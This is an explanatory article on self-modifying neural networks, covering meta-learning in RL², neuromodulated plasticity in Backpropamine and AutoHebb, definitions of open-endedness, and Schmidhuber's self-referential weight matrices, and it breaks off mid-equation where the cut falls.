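# Self-modifying neural networks as a route to open-ended learning, and their limits and risks

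## What it means for a neural network to modify itself

A self-modifying neural network uses its own computation to change its weights, connections or learning rule while it runs. Most networks in use do not do this; engineers train them and then deploy a fixed version. In 1993, Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks that compute their own weight changes, and researchers have since tried the idea in small maze-running agents and in language models with billions of weights. The idea appeals partly because a system that can change how it learns might keep learning beyond the limits of the procedure its designers gave it.

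### Weights, activations and training

A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons and usually arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. In an ordinary network, the activations change with each new input while the weights stay the same.

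Training sets the weights. It needs a loss, which is a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and a procedure for lowering it. The usual procedure is gradient descent. For every weight it works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

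Here $\theta$ is the set of all weights, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its slope and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose a network has one weight, $w = 1$, which multiplies the input, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to $w$ is −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the squared error is 0.64. Training a large model repeats this step many times over billions of weights.

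A learning rule is a procedure that turns experience into changes to a network's weights. Examples include gradient descent and Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. In ordinary training, the learning rule is a program outside the network.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training a general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then trains the model further for its intended use and releases it. After that, the weights stay frozen while the model generates text, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. Developers may train the model again and release a new version, but the model does not make these changes itself. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a practical reason for keeping the weights frozen.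 Between its release and its retirement, a model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an external sign-off. These all refer to one specific set of weights, so if the weights change, the running model is untested.

### Two loops of learning

A network with frozen weights can still learn, in a sense. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward. In each lifetime, the agent had two attempts, or episodes, to find a randomly placed target in a randomly generated maze. It earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every time step. The maze and the target stayed the same for both episodes, so a good agent explores during the first and heads straight for the target in the second. The next lifetime used a new maze, where the old location was useless.

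Learning happens here in two loops. The inner loop is the learning within one lifetime, when the agent finds out where that lifetime's target is. The slower outer loop shapes how the inner loop learns. Here, it was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusted the weights over many lifetimes, using 1,000 mazes. The network was recurrent, meaning that its activations feed back into it at the next step, and the researchers carried those activations over from the first episode to the second. Because the weights did not change within a lifetime, the agent could only retain what it learned about the target in these activations.

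On 1,000 separately generated small mazes, the best trained agent's successful searches took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The agent still occasionally forgot the target's location and had to search again. It did not improve further when Duan and colleagues let it continue for a third, fourth and fifth episode, where the averages were 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps. The outer loop had only rewarded lifetimes of two episodes.

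Learning of this two-level kind is meta-learning, or learning to learn. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, contrast it with ordinary training by means of animal pictures. An ordinary network trains on many images of cats and dogs and can then tell cats from dogs, but nobody has reason to expect it to tell cats from horses. A meta-learner trains on many small tasks, each with different animals and only a few images, and its test is how well it does on new animals after a few examples. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, put the structure into symbols. The inner loop is a function $f_\theta$ that takes the data $D$ gathered so far in a lifetime and returns the settings $\phi$ by which the agent now acts. The outer loop looks for the $\theta$ that earns the most reward, averaged over tasks $M$ from some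 distribution $p(M)$:

$$\phi = f_\theta(D), \qquad \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\text{reward over one lifetime in } M\right]$$

The outer loop needs much more data than ordinary training, and the inner loop it produces may do poorly on tasks unlike those in $p(M)$.

### What can change while the network runs

The RL² agent is at the bottom of the scale of self-modification because only its activations change during its lifetime. Language models do something similar in in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model handles a new case in the same way. *When Context Sticks* (2026) credits the GPT-3 paper with the view that this is meta-learning, with gradient training as the outer loop and the processing of the prompt as the inner one. The weights stay as the developer's training run left them. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually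 in Its Weights?* (2026) compares this arrangement with storing facts in the weights. In one condition, the original model receives a fact in its prompt along with a question about it, and the fact is available only as long as the prompt is. In the other, training writes 20 facts into the weights one after another, and the model must answer with no fact in the prompt. Networks that change only their activations are not self-modifying in the sense used here, however well they learn.

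At the next level of self-modification, the network controls the size of its weight changes. In *Backpropamine* (Miconi, Rawal and colleagues, 2020), a connection has a fixed part and a plastic part, which changes during the network's lifetime. At every moment, the network computes a signal that sets how strongly, and in which direction, the plastic parts change. This is called neuromodulation, after the chemicals such as dopamine that do a comparable job in brains. The signal always scales the same quantity, a Hebbian product of the activity at the two ends of the connection, which was chosen by people. Gradient descent, working between lifetimes, sets the fixed parts and how plastic each connection is.

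A network can also compute the new values of its weights. Some designs rewrite a set of weights at every step of the input, so that these fast weights serve as short-term memory. In a recent example, a language model from Jiajun Fan and colleagues adjusts some of its own trained weights. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks this may come to count as a turning point. The machinery that produces the new values typically stays fixed after an outer loop has trained it.

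One reason for a network to modify its own weights, even though activations can already carry an inner loop, is that weights offer far more room to store what it learns. A recurrent layer of 200 units has 200 activations but 40,000 connections among its units.

Changes to the wiring alter which connections exist. In most networks, a person decides this before training starts. Miconi and colleagues suggest that the outer loop may eventually have to design the architecture as well as tune it. A network that adds and removes connections while it runs goes further, but it does so by a fixed criterion, usually one that a person wrote. There is no sharp border between these changes and the previous kinds, because a connection with a weight of zero has the same effect as no connection.

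At the top of the scale, the learning rule itself changes. A network is self-referential if the weights that produce the changes are among the weights that change. Even then, the arithmetic that turns an output into a weight change stays fixed during the run, as does the loss or reward that the outer loop used to select the starting weights. A person chose both. Beck and colleagues note that meta-learning shifts human effort from designing the learning algorithm to designing the training environments and the form that a learned algorithm can take. A network high on this scale can therefore still be limited by the training environments someone chose, such as a set of mazes.

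### Open-endedness

Whether a system keeps producing anything new is a separate question from how much of itself it can change. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes the closed-ended case as one where the task, vocabulary, objective and check on success are all fixed in advance. The most useful definition of open-endedness here comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or game strategies, and an observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. The observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing only the first $t$ is $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

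Novelty means that an observer whose knowledge is frozen at time $t$ will always meet later artifacts that are harder to predict:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that an observer who has seen a longer history predicts any given later artifact better:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

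The papers of a good research group are both novel and learnable to a student who follows them. The later papers would have baffled the student at the start, but reading the earlier ones makes them easier to understand. A television that shows random static lacks novelty, because once the observer has learned the statistics of static, later screens are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps jumping to an unrelated channel lacks learnability, because seeing the past channels doesn't help the observer predict the next.

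The verdict depends on the observer and on how long the observer watches. AlphaGo, the Go program, kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and from which they could learn, but an oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it. Hughes and colleagues also discuss AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. They judge it open-ended for about a month of training, after which novelty began to level off because the task space was not rich enough and the network was too small. (Read strictly, the novelty condition cannot hold over a finite period, since the last artifact has no successor, so a verdict of this kind is an approximation.)

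A network can change its own weights without being open-ended, as the maze task in *Backpropamine* illustrates. The maze layout never changes, a hidden reward sits in a randomly chosen square in each lifetime, and the plastic parts of the weights return to zero when a new lifetime begins. After the outer loop has finished, the weights still change throughout every lifetime. But if the record of each lifetime counts as one artifact, every artifact is a fresh draw from the same distribution. An observer with knowledge frozen at time $t$ therefore has the same expected error on the next lifetime as on one a million lifetimes later, whereas the novelty condition requires that error to increase.

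Open-ended learning does not require a network to modify itself. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft with the help of a language model, sets itself tasks, writes programs to solve them and stores the ones that work in a library for reuse. Hughes and colleagues count it among existing open-ended systems and note that it improves without any update to the model's weights. AlphaGo's weights did change in training, but a learning algorithm designed by people changed them. Hughes and colleagues do argue that the large pre-trained models of the time were not open-ended, because an observer who can model a fixed training set will eventually be able to predict what a model trained on it produces. But this argument depends on the data staying fixed, and they concede that periodic retraining or a changing context weakens it. Open-ended learning does need something to accumulate, which can be either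 a library of programs or a set of weights.

Not everyone accepts the Hughes definition. *TerraLingua* (2026) observes that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to say in advance what they will measure, while open-ended systems produce novelty along dimensions that nobody listed. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) makes the sharper objection that an agent could generate novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. It instead calls an environment open-ended if some agent can keep increasing, in proportion to time, the amount of information about the environment it needs to reach its level of reward. The paper proves that many standard bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs, are not open-ended in this sense. With finitely many options, the information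 needed can never exceed the logarithm of their number. The hidden-reward maze is not open-ended for a similar reason, since the only unknown in a lifetime is which square holds the reward. The two definitions therefore agree about the maze, and the rest of the discussion uses the Hughes definition because it applies to systems of any kind, not only to bandits.

### The claim to be judged

Miconi and colleagues reported that gradient descent can train networks with neuromodulated plastic weights, and wrote that this opens "a new research direction into optimizing large-scale self-modifying neural networks". Two of the four authors, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on POET, one of the systems that Hughes and colleagues use to illustrate open-endedness. The paper also describes a further level of learning, called meta-meta-learning, that its experiments did not test. A network that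 controls its own weight changes might come to contain a learning algorithm of its own, which might in turn shape the network into a meta-learner. Miconi and colleagues argue that this is realistic because people learn how to learn within their lifetimes, and evolution, which is also an optimisation process, produced people. This is a fair argument that such a system can exist, but much weaker evidence that gradient descent will find one with a practical amount of computation.

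The first question in judging the claim is whether self-modification works. To show that it does, a self-modifying network needs to beat an ordinary recurrent network of similar size, because activations alone can support an inner loop. Beating a network that cannot learn at all during its lifetime would show little.

An outer loop may not find a good self-modifying network even when one exists. *RL²* gives an example from a system in which only the activations changed within a lifetime. On its hardest bandit problem, with 50 options and 500 choices, the trained network collected an average reward of 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a strategy that mathematicians had worked out by hand. When Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins strategy, it matched that strategy's performance. The network could therefore represent the better algorithm, but reinforcement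 learning in the outer loop had failed to find it.

Self-modification also makes safety harder to establish, because the tests and sign-offs used for a frozen model become unreliable when the weights can change after release. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that an open-ended system's safety varies over time, so a single check at deployment cannot establish it.

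## Backpropamine and AutoHebb, networks that decide when their connections change

### A connection in two parts

The networks in *Backpropamine* build on an earlier design, in which connections changed all the time at a rate that the network could not influence. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, gave each connection its fixed and plastic parts. The fixed part is an ordinary weight, $w$. The plastic part is a Hebbian trace, a running record of how active the units at the two ends have been together, multiplied by a plasticity coefficient, $\alpha$, which sets how much that record counts. The effective weight is the sum of the two parts, so unit $j$ computes its output from the units $i$ that feed it as

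$$x_j(t) = \sigma\Big\{\sum_i \big(w_{i,j} + \alpha_{i,j}\,\mathrm{Hebb}_{i,j}(t)\big)\,x_i(t-1)\Big\}$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The trace starts each lifetime at zero, and at every step it grows by the product of the two activities, scaled by a rate $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{Hebb}_{i,j}(t+1) = \mathrm{Clip}\big(\mathrm{Hebb}_{i,j}(t) + \eta\, x_i(t-1)\,x_j(t)\big)$$

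The Clip function cuts the trace off at −1 and 1. Without some such limit, Hebbian learning runs away, because a stronger connection makes its two units more active together, which strengthens it further. (The 2018 version used a gradual decay or a normalising term instead of a hard cut.)

Between lifetimes, gradient descent adjusts $w$, $\alpha$ and $\eta$. It can do this because the trace consists of sums and products of activities. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing slopes, works backwards from the loss through every operation that contributed to it, including the trace's updates, which it handles like an ordinary layer.

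These networks were very good at fast memorisation. In one of the 2018 experiments, a network saw two 50-bit patterns and then had to complete a damaged copy of one of them. A plastic network with 51 neurons reached a mean error below 0.01 within 2,000 training episodes. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, needed 2,050 neurons and about 500,000 episodes, and its solution was still imperfect. Miconi and colleagues point out that the task favours plastic networks, because researchers had known since 1982 how to solve it with hand-designed Hebbian connections. On Omniglot, which tests recognition of a handwritten character after one example of each of five characters, the plastic network scored 98.3%, close to other methods, the best of which reached 99.07%.

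In this design a coincidence that came before a reward leaves the same mark as one that came before nothing. For *Backpropamine*, Miconi and colleagues replaced the constant $\eta$ with a signal $M(t)$, which is an output of the network:

$$\mathrm{Hebb}_{i,j}(t+1) = \mathrm{Clip}\big(\mathrm{Hebb}_{i,j}(t) + M(t)\, x_i(t-1)\,x_j(t)\big)$$

Suppose, for example, that a connection has $w = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and its units have activities of 0.8 and 0.5, whose product is 0.4. If $M = 1$, the trace rises from 0 to 0.4 and the effective weight rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the same activities recur at the next step with $M = -0.5$, the trace falls to 0.2 and the effective weight to 0.4. If $M$ were 0, neither would change, however active the units were.

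The signal is trainable for the same reason as the rest of the network. A small increase in $M$ at the first step raises the effective weight by 0.2 ($\alpha x_i x_j$) times that increase. The gradient therefore shows whether a larger or smaller $M$ at that moment would have led to a better outcome, and gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce $M$ accordingly.

Rewards often come later than the activity that earned them, and by then the units may be doing something else. A second version of the rule deals with this by means of an eligibility trace, $E$, a short-lived record of recent coincidences that changes the connection only if the signal arrives in time:

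$$\mathrm{Hebb}_{i,j}(t+1) = \mathrm{Clip}\big(\mathrm{Hebb}_{i,j}(t) + M(t)\,E_{i,j}(t)\big)$$

$$E_{i,j}(t+1) = E_{i,j}(t) + \eta\,\big[x_i(t-1)\,x_j(t) - E_{i,j}(t)\big]$$

This is modeled on dopamine, which in several animal experiments acted on connections that had been active within about the last second. Suppose $\eta = 0.5$ and the two units in the example are active together once, then become inactive. The eligibility trace rises to 0.2, then falls to 0.1 a step later. If $M$ then rises from 0 to 1, the Hebbian trace gains 0.1 and the effective weight becomes 0.35. Under the simpler rule, the weight would have stayed at 0.3, because the product of the activities was already zero by the time $M$ rose.

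### What the modulated networks could do

The first of the three *Backpropamine* experiments imitates an animal conditioning task. In each lifetime, four random 20-bit patterns serve as cues, and one of them is secretly the target. In each round, the network receives two cues in succession and must indicate whether the target was one of them. It earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. A lifetime lasts 200 steps, which is enough for about 15 rounds.

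Networks with either form of modulation learned the task. Plastic networks without modulation failed, and so did ordinary recurrent networks with the same 200 recurrent units. The case for self-modification needs comparisons like this, though this one is not perfectly even, because each plastic connection has a second trained number, $\alpha$, that an ordinary connection lacks. In an easier version with four fixed cues of 4 bits each, plastic networks without modulation also learned the task, but more slowly. Miconi and colleagues suspect that modulation helps most when a network has to memorise an unfamiliar pattern and its link to reward at the same time.

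They also recorded the signal in successful networks and found that it varied considerably between runs. After a reward, it tended to go negative in one network and positive in another. Because $M$ multiplies coefficients that can have either sign, its own sign has no fixed meaning, and nobody can read it as a measure of reward without studying the network that produced it.

The second experiment used the 9 by 9 maze with the hidden reward. The agent sees only the 3 by 3 squares around it and is moved to a random square each time it finds the reward, so it scores well if it remembers where the reward is and can find its way back from anywhere. In the 2018 paper, plastic networks had already beaten ordinary recurrent ones on this task, but only when each connection had its own coefficient $\alpha$. Networks with one shared $\alpha$ got stuck at a low score. Modulated networks, with 100 recurrent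 units, collected even more reward than the plastic ones.

The third experiment, on language, was the only one with large networks. They were trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with 929,000 training words. Performance was measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that a model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among 100 words. Miconi and colleagues made some of the connections in LSTMs plastic and matched the number of trained parameters to that of the ordinary LSTM.

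| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small LSTM, 4.8 million parameters | 104.26 |
| with plasticity | 103.80 |
| with plasticity and simple modulation | 102.65 |
| with plasticity, modulation and eligibility traces | 102.48 |
| Large LSTM, 24.2 million parameters | 62.48 |
| with plasticity and simple modulation | 61.44 |

The gains are statistically significant, except for the last step in the small model, where eligibility traces fell just short of significance. But they are very small. Perplexity improved by about 1.7% in both models, and its logarithm, the loss that training lowers, improved by about 0.4%. For the large model, the researchers left out a regularisation technique that its original designers had used and cut the batch size to 7 to save computation, so they compared two weakened models. On the other hand, they took all other settings from the ordinary LSTM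 without tuning them for the plastic one. They hoped that consistent gains of this sort would matter because so many products relied on LSTMs. Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in language modelling, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that gradient descent could train a self-modifying network of 24 million parameters without making it worse.

### The case for a research direction

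Miconi and colleagues take these results to suggest that neuromodulated networks could be made much larger. Evolutionary algorithms had produced such networks for years, but only with some hundreds of connections, because evolution has to find a good direction of change by trying random ones. Gradient descent computes the direction, so if it can train modulated networks at all, it should be able to train them at the same sizes as ordinary networks.

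In RL², and in a similar method from Jane Wang and colleagues, people designed the algorithm that changes the weights. A network that controls its own weight changes might replace that algorithm, and it could base the changes on anything it can compute, such as surprise or a prediction of reward. Learning would then have three levels. An outer loop would shape how the network changes its weights. Over many episodes, those changes would turn the network into a good learner, which would then learn the details of each episode in its activations. This is the proposed meta-meta-learning, and evolution is cited as evidence that it can exist.

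Training by backpropagation scales better with the number of connections than with the length of a lifetime. A layer of 200 units has 40,000 traces, and backpropagation needs the value of each at every step. That makes 8 million values for a lifetime of 200 steps and 800 million for one of 20,000 steps, all of which the computer must either store or recompute. The extra middle level requires long lifetimes. In the maze and cue experiments, the traces return to zero after each episode, so nothing carries over from one episode to the next for the middle level to use.

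The network also has less control over its learning than the phrase "its own learning rule" suggests. In the maze and cue tasks, $M(t)$ is a single number that can speed up, stop or reverse Hebbian learning in all the plastic connections together. The activities and the coefficients that gradient descent fixed beforehand then determine which connections strengthen and which weaken. By contrast, backpropagation, which the network's own rule is supposed to replace, computes a separate slope for every weight.

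People still choose what the outer loop rewards, and gradient descent shapes $M$ to increase that reward. The example of evolution offers little reassurance about how much computation the search would take, because evolution needed hundreds of millions of years of animal lives.

Miconi and colleagues name several obstacles of their own. They want more than one modulating signal, as brains seem to have, and harder tasks that would make use of eligibility traces and of several levels of learning. Their most technical worry is that Hebbian learning interferes with learning from reward. On average, the change in a connection is

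$$\mathbb{E}[M x_i x_j] = \mathbb{E}[M]\,\mathbb{E}[x_i x_j] + \mathrm{Cov}(M,\, x_i x_j)$$

If $M$ tracks reward, the covariance term strengthens connections whose activity coincides with better results. The other term strengthens any connections between units that are active together, whether or not they are useful, and in general it disappears only if $M$ averages zero.

### Evolved networks that learn an unfamiliar task

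In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2023) built the missing level on a very small scale, with a network of 70 neurons. Each task is one of 16 rules that turn two binary signals, shown one after the other, into a yes or a no. In each trial of 50 time steps, the network has to hold the first signal in its activations until the second arrives, then answer and receive feedback. A lifetime consists of 400 trials under a single rule. The plastic weights keep their values between trials, so the network can gradually learn the rule. Evolution works across lifetimes. Each generation tests 500 mutated copies of the network and shifts the fixed weights and plasticity coefficients towards those of the copies that made the smallest errors in the last 100 trials. Miconi used evolution because he thought backpropagating through a lifetime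 of 20,000 steps was infeasible.

His plasticity rule avoids the interference between Hebbian and reward learning. Random disturbances occasionally push a neuron's activity up or down, and the rule changes a connection by the product of its input, the disturbance and the reward. Because the disturbances average to zero, a constant reward produces no change on average.

Miconi evolved the network on 14 of the 16 rules, withholding "are the two signals the same?" and its opposite. The withheld question is the hardest in the set because neither signal alone gives any hint of the answer. After 1,000 generations, the network could learn it within a lifetime from feedback alone. Before evolution, it had shown little learning of any kind.

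The control experiments are more informative than the headline result. Without plasticity, the network learned neither the training rules nor an easier rule withheld from training, even with twice as many neurons. That version amounts to RL² with evolution in the outer loop, so here a self-modifying network did beat one that learns only in its activations. When Miconi allowed plasticity only among 10 of the neurons, which left about 100 plastic connections, the network still learned the withheld rule, though less reliably. The extra storage in connections therefore does not fully explain the advantage. A plastic network that went through 1,000 tasks in one long lifetime, with no evolution, stayed at chance on the withheld rule, so plasticity alone was not enough either.

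So three levels of learning can work in an artificial network, but it is less clear how far this result goes towards the original proposal. The withheld rule belongs to the same closed set of 16 as the training rules, and Miconi concedes that tasks this simple are closer to "learning to memorize" than to learning to learn. Each lifetime contains one task, after which everything resets. The experiment took 1,000 generations of 500 lifetimes of 400 trials, or 200 million trials, to produce a network that learns how to combine two bits. The reward signal that controls plasticity comes from outside the network. Miconi gained the third level but gave up gradient descent in the outer loop and the network's control over its own plasticity, the two features on which the *Backpropamine* argument rested.

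### AutoHebb

The next networks in this line again had both features, but only two levels of learning. In *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, Miconi and Kay (2023) trained modulated plastic networks on transitive inference, which means concluding that A ranks above C after learning that A ranks above B and B above C. They found that the networks did this by bringing items from earlier trials back into working memory, which let them revise what they had stored about items not on display.

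Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, simplified the design. Their main network is feedforward, meaning that signals run from input to output without loops. No activations carry over from one trial to the next, so anything the network learns during a lifetime must be in its plastic weights. A separate control network receives two inputs after each answer: the activity in the main network's last hidden layer, and a feedback signal that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. From these it computes a single number, $m$, which gates the changes in the plastic weights $P_i$ of layer $i$:

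$$P_i(t+1) = \lambda P_i(t) + \eta\, m\, h_i h_{i-1}^{\top}$$

Neuroscientists call this a three-factor rule because each change depends on the activity before the connection ($h_{i-1}$), the activity after it ($h_i$) and the global signal $m$. The constant $\lambda$ can make old changes fade, but in most of the experiments it was 1, so they did not fade. The rule is close to the simpler one in *Backpropamine*. In both networks, gradient descent trains the fixed weights over as many as 100,000 episodes, and the plastic weights start each episode at zero.

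In the ranking task, each episode has eight new items, which are random strings of 100 entries with a hidden order. The network is shown 20 pairs of neighbours in that order and is told after each answer whether it was right. The test pairs are not neighbours and exclude the top and bottom items, which always win or always lose and so require no inference. In a similar grouping task, the network learns that some items belong to the same group and others do not, and must infer the rest. Each task also has a linking version. For ranking, the network learns two separate lists of four, is given a few trials that place the last item of one above the first item of the other, and must then order all eight. For grouping, it learns that a new item belongs with an old one and must infer the new item's other relations. Levine and colleagues had not trained the networks on either linking version.

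The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would score 50. MAML trains starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. ANML also has a learned modulating network, but it changes its weights by gradient descent. The unmodulated Hebbian network receives the feedback as an extra input instead.

| Model | Ranking | Linked lists | Grouping | Linked groups |
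|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb, two control networks | 98.6 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 87.2 |
| AutoHebb, one control network | 90.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 | 89.2 |
| Hebbian, unmodulated | 87.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 68.4 |
| ANML | 70.2 | 60.1 | 83.1 | 77.6 |
| MAML | 69.7 | 62.1 | 50.2 | 50.0 |

Another test measured continual learning. The network learned a ranking and then a grouping, or the reverse, with no cue about which task it was doing, and then had to answer questions about both. AutoHebb with two control networks scored about 88% on ranking and 77% on grouping in either order, and none of the other methods tested did well on both. On grouping, it was much weaker at recognising pairs from the same group (61% to 64% correct) than pairs from different groups (more than 90%). With one control network, the results varied so much between runs that the average means little.

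A test of repetition gives the clearest sign that the control network regulates learning. After the usual 20 trials, Levine and colleagues showed one pair of neighbouring items 100 more times. The repetition damaged what ANML and another gradient-based learner had stored about other pairs that included those items. AutoHebb had not been trained for this situation, but its answers hardly changed, because $m$ fell to zero within about 20 repetitions and the plastic weights stopped changing.

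To test which components of AutoHebb matter, Levine and colleagues mostly compared it with rivals that lack one of them, rather than removing the components one at a time. This is weaker evidence than an ablation because the rivals differ in other ways too. ANML, for instance, lacks the Hebbian rule but also has a different inner loop. The unmodulated Hebbian network is the fairest comparison because it shares the architecture of AutoHebb's main network. AutoHebb with one control network clearly outperforms it on grouping, but their margins of error overlap on ranking. None of the twelve rivals is a recurrent network or transformer that learns in its activations while its weights stay fixed. The experiments are therefore evidence for AutoHebb over other ways of changing weights, but they do not show whether a network needs to change its weights for these tasks.

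The paper uses "zero-shot" for answers about pairs that the network has not seen, which is accurate within a lifetime. During training, however, the outer loop also scored the network on non-neighbouring pairs, and gave them three times the weight of the others. Gradient descent therefore trained the network directly to infer a ranking, with new items each time. The linking results are more impressive in this respect, as is the finding that a network trained on eight items could rank 14. At 20 items, some of its inferences fell to chance, and ANML did better in grouping tasks with more than five groups.

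Levine and colleagues then simplified the ranking network to find out what it had learned. The smallest version that still worked stores one number per item, its rank, and compares two items by subtracting one rank from the other. Its control signal depended almost entirely on the feedback, so they replaced it with a simple rule that changes nothing after a correct answer and moves both ranks in proportion to their difference after a wrong one. Suppose C should rank above D, but C's stored rank is 0.1 and D's is 0.3. The difference is −0.2, which gives the wrong answer. With a learning rate of 0.7, C rises by 0.14 to 0.24 and D falls by 0.14 to 0.16, which puts them in the right order. Non-neighbours need no further learning, because numbers that put B above C and C above D also put B above D.

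This simplified rule is a close relative of the perceptron rule from the late 1950s, which also changes weights only after mistakes. For ranking, then, the outer loop rediscovered a known idea. Linking two lists requires more, because a network that changes only the two items it has just seen leaves the rest of each list where it was. The smallest network that could link lists had plastic weights in two layers. The first layer stores which items have appeared together, so a change in one item's rank spreads to its former partners. Levine and colleagues proved that, with suitable learning rates and two well-learned lists, a single linking trial can put every item in order.

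AutoHebb has an outer loop of gradient descent and an inner loop of modulated plasticity. It lacks the intermediate level that *Backpropamine* proposed, which would improve the inner loop during a lifetime. Its networks are not much larger than the earlier ones, and most of their layers have 200 units, the same as the recurrent layer in the old cue task. Training was cheap, taking between 8 and 26 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip. But backpropagating through long lifetimes takes a lot of memory, so Levine and colleagues had to process each batch in pieces for the networks that learned two tasks in a row, even though those networks had few weights. Adding more layers to them would have required extra methods to keep the gradients stable.

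Researchers have taken neuromodulation to larger networks by keeping backpropagation as the learning rule. Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, address the tendency of networks to lose their ability to learn over a long series of tasks. Their system keeps two sets of weights, the current ones ($\theta$) and a slow-moving average of them ($\phi$). For each input, a controller computes how neuron $i$ should mix the two:

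$$w^i = \alpha^i_{\mathrm{SM}}\,\theta^i + \alpha^i_{\mathrm{WC}}\,\phi^i$$

Two further signals adjust the neuron's response to negative inputs and add an offset to its output. The researchers tested versions up to the size of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The system outperformed methods designed to preserve the ability to learn, especially at memorising arbitrary labels that changed with each task. Ordinary backpropagation trains the weights and the controller together as the tasks arrive, so the system needs no outer loop over many lifetimes. The controller changes the effective weights from one input to the next, but all lasting changes come from a learning rule that people wrote.

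## Self-referential weight matrices, which rewrite the weights that produce the rewriting

### One network with no learning rule above it

In the networks described so far, a fixed component controls how the other weights change. AutoHebb's control network, for example, keeps the weights that gradient descent gave it throughout a lifetime. The idea of removing this fixed component goes back to 1993, when Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, described a recurrent network that can read and rewrite all of its own weights, including those that control the reading and rewriting. He argued that every hard-wired learning rule has limitations, whereas people reflect on how they learn and adapt their methods to the problem.

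Every connection in this network has an address, written as a binary number. One group of units spells out the address of a connection to inspect, and the weight of that connection arrives at a special input unit one step later. Another group spells out the address of a connection to change, and a further unit, $\Delta$, gives the size of the change:

$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\; g\big(\lVert \mathrm{adr}(w_{ij}) - \mathrm{mod}(t)\rVert^2\big)$$

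Here $\mathrm{adr}(w_{ij})$ is the connection's address and $\mathrm{mod}(t)$ is the address the network has just produced. The function $g$ is close to 1 when the two match and close to 0 otherwise. Ten units are enough to address 1,000 connections. The network also receives its errors as input, so in principle it could compute weight changes from its mistakes, as a learning rule does. Because $g$ is smooth, gradient descent can differentiate through all these steps to adjust the network's initial weights.

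The design required too much computation to be practical. Schmidhuber's training method tracks how every current weight depends on every initial weight, which takes $n^2$ numbers for $n$ connections and on the order of $n^2 \log n$ operations per time step. For the 40,000 connections of a 200-unit layer, that is 1.6 billion numbers and roughly 24 billion operations per step. In his retrospective *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) estimates that computing cost about 100 million times more in 1987 than it does now. He also expected training to get stuck in local minima, where no small change to the weights helps even though much better settings exist. In a companion paper, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm*, Schmidhuber (1993) calls the design a thought experiment and leaves experiments for the future.

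A recent toy version, cybertronai's *self-referential-weight-matrix*, has only 169 trained parameters. It identifies which of four logical functions is in use from four examples, then answers with 99.6% accuracy. But its weights have a fixed part and a changing part that resets after every episode, as in *Backpropamine*. The developer expected a single, fully modifiable matrix to be much harder to train and had not tried it.

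### The modern version, step by step

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, dropped the addresses and treated the weight matrix as a memory. Multiplying the matrix by a vector called a key gives the value stored under that key. To change itself, the matrix produces a key whose value it will alter, a query that retrieves the new value, and a learning rate that says how far to move from the old value towards the new one. At each time step it turns the input $x_t$ into an output $y_t$ and these three quantities:

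$$y_t,\; k_t,\; q_t,\; \beta_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(x_t)$$

It then looks up the old value $\bar v_t$ and the new value $v_t$ in itself:

$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$

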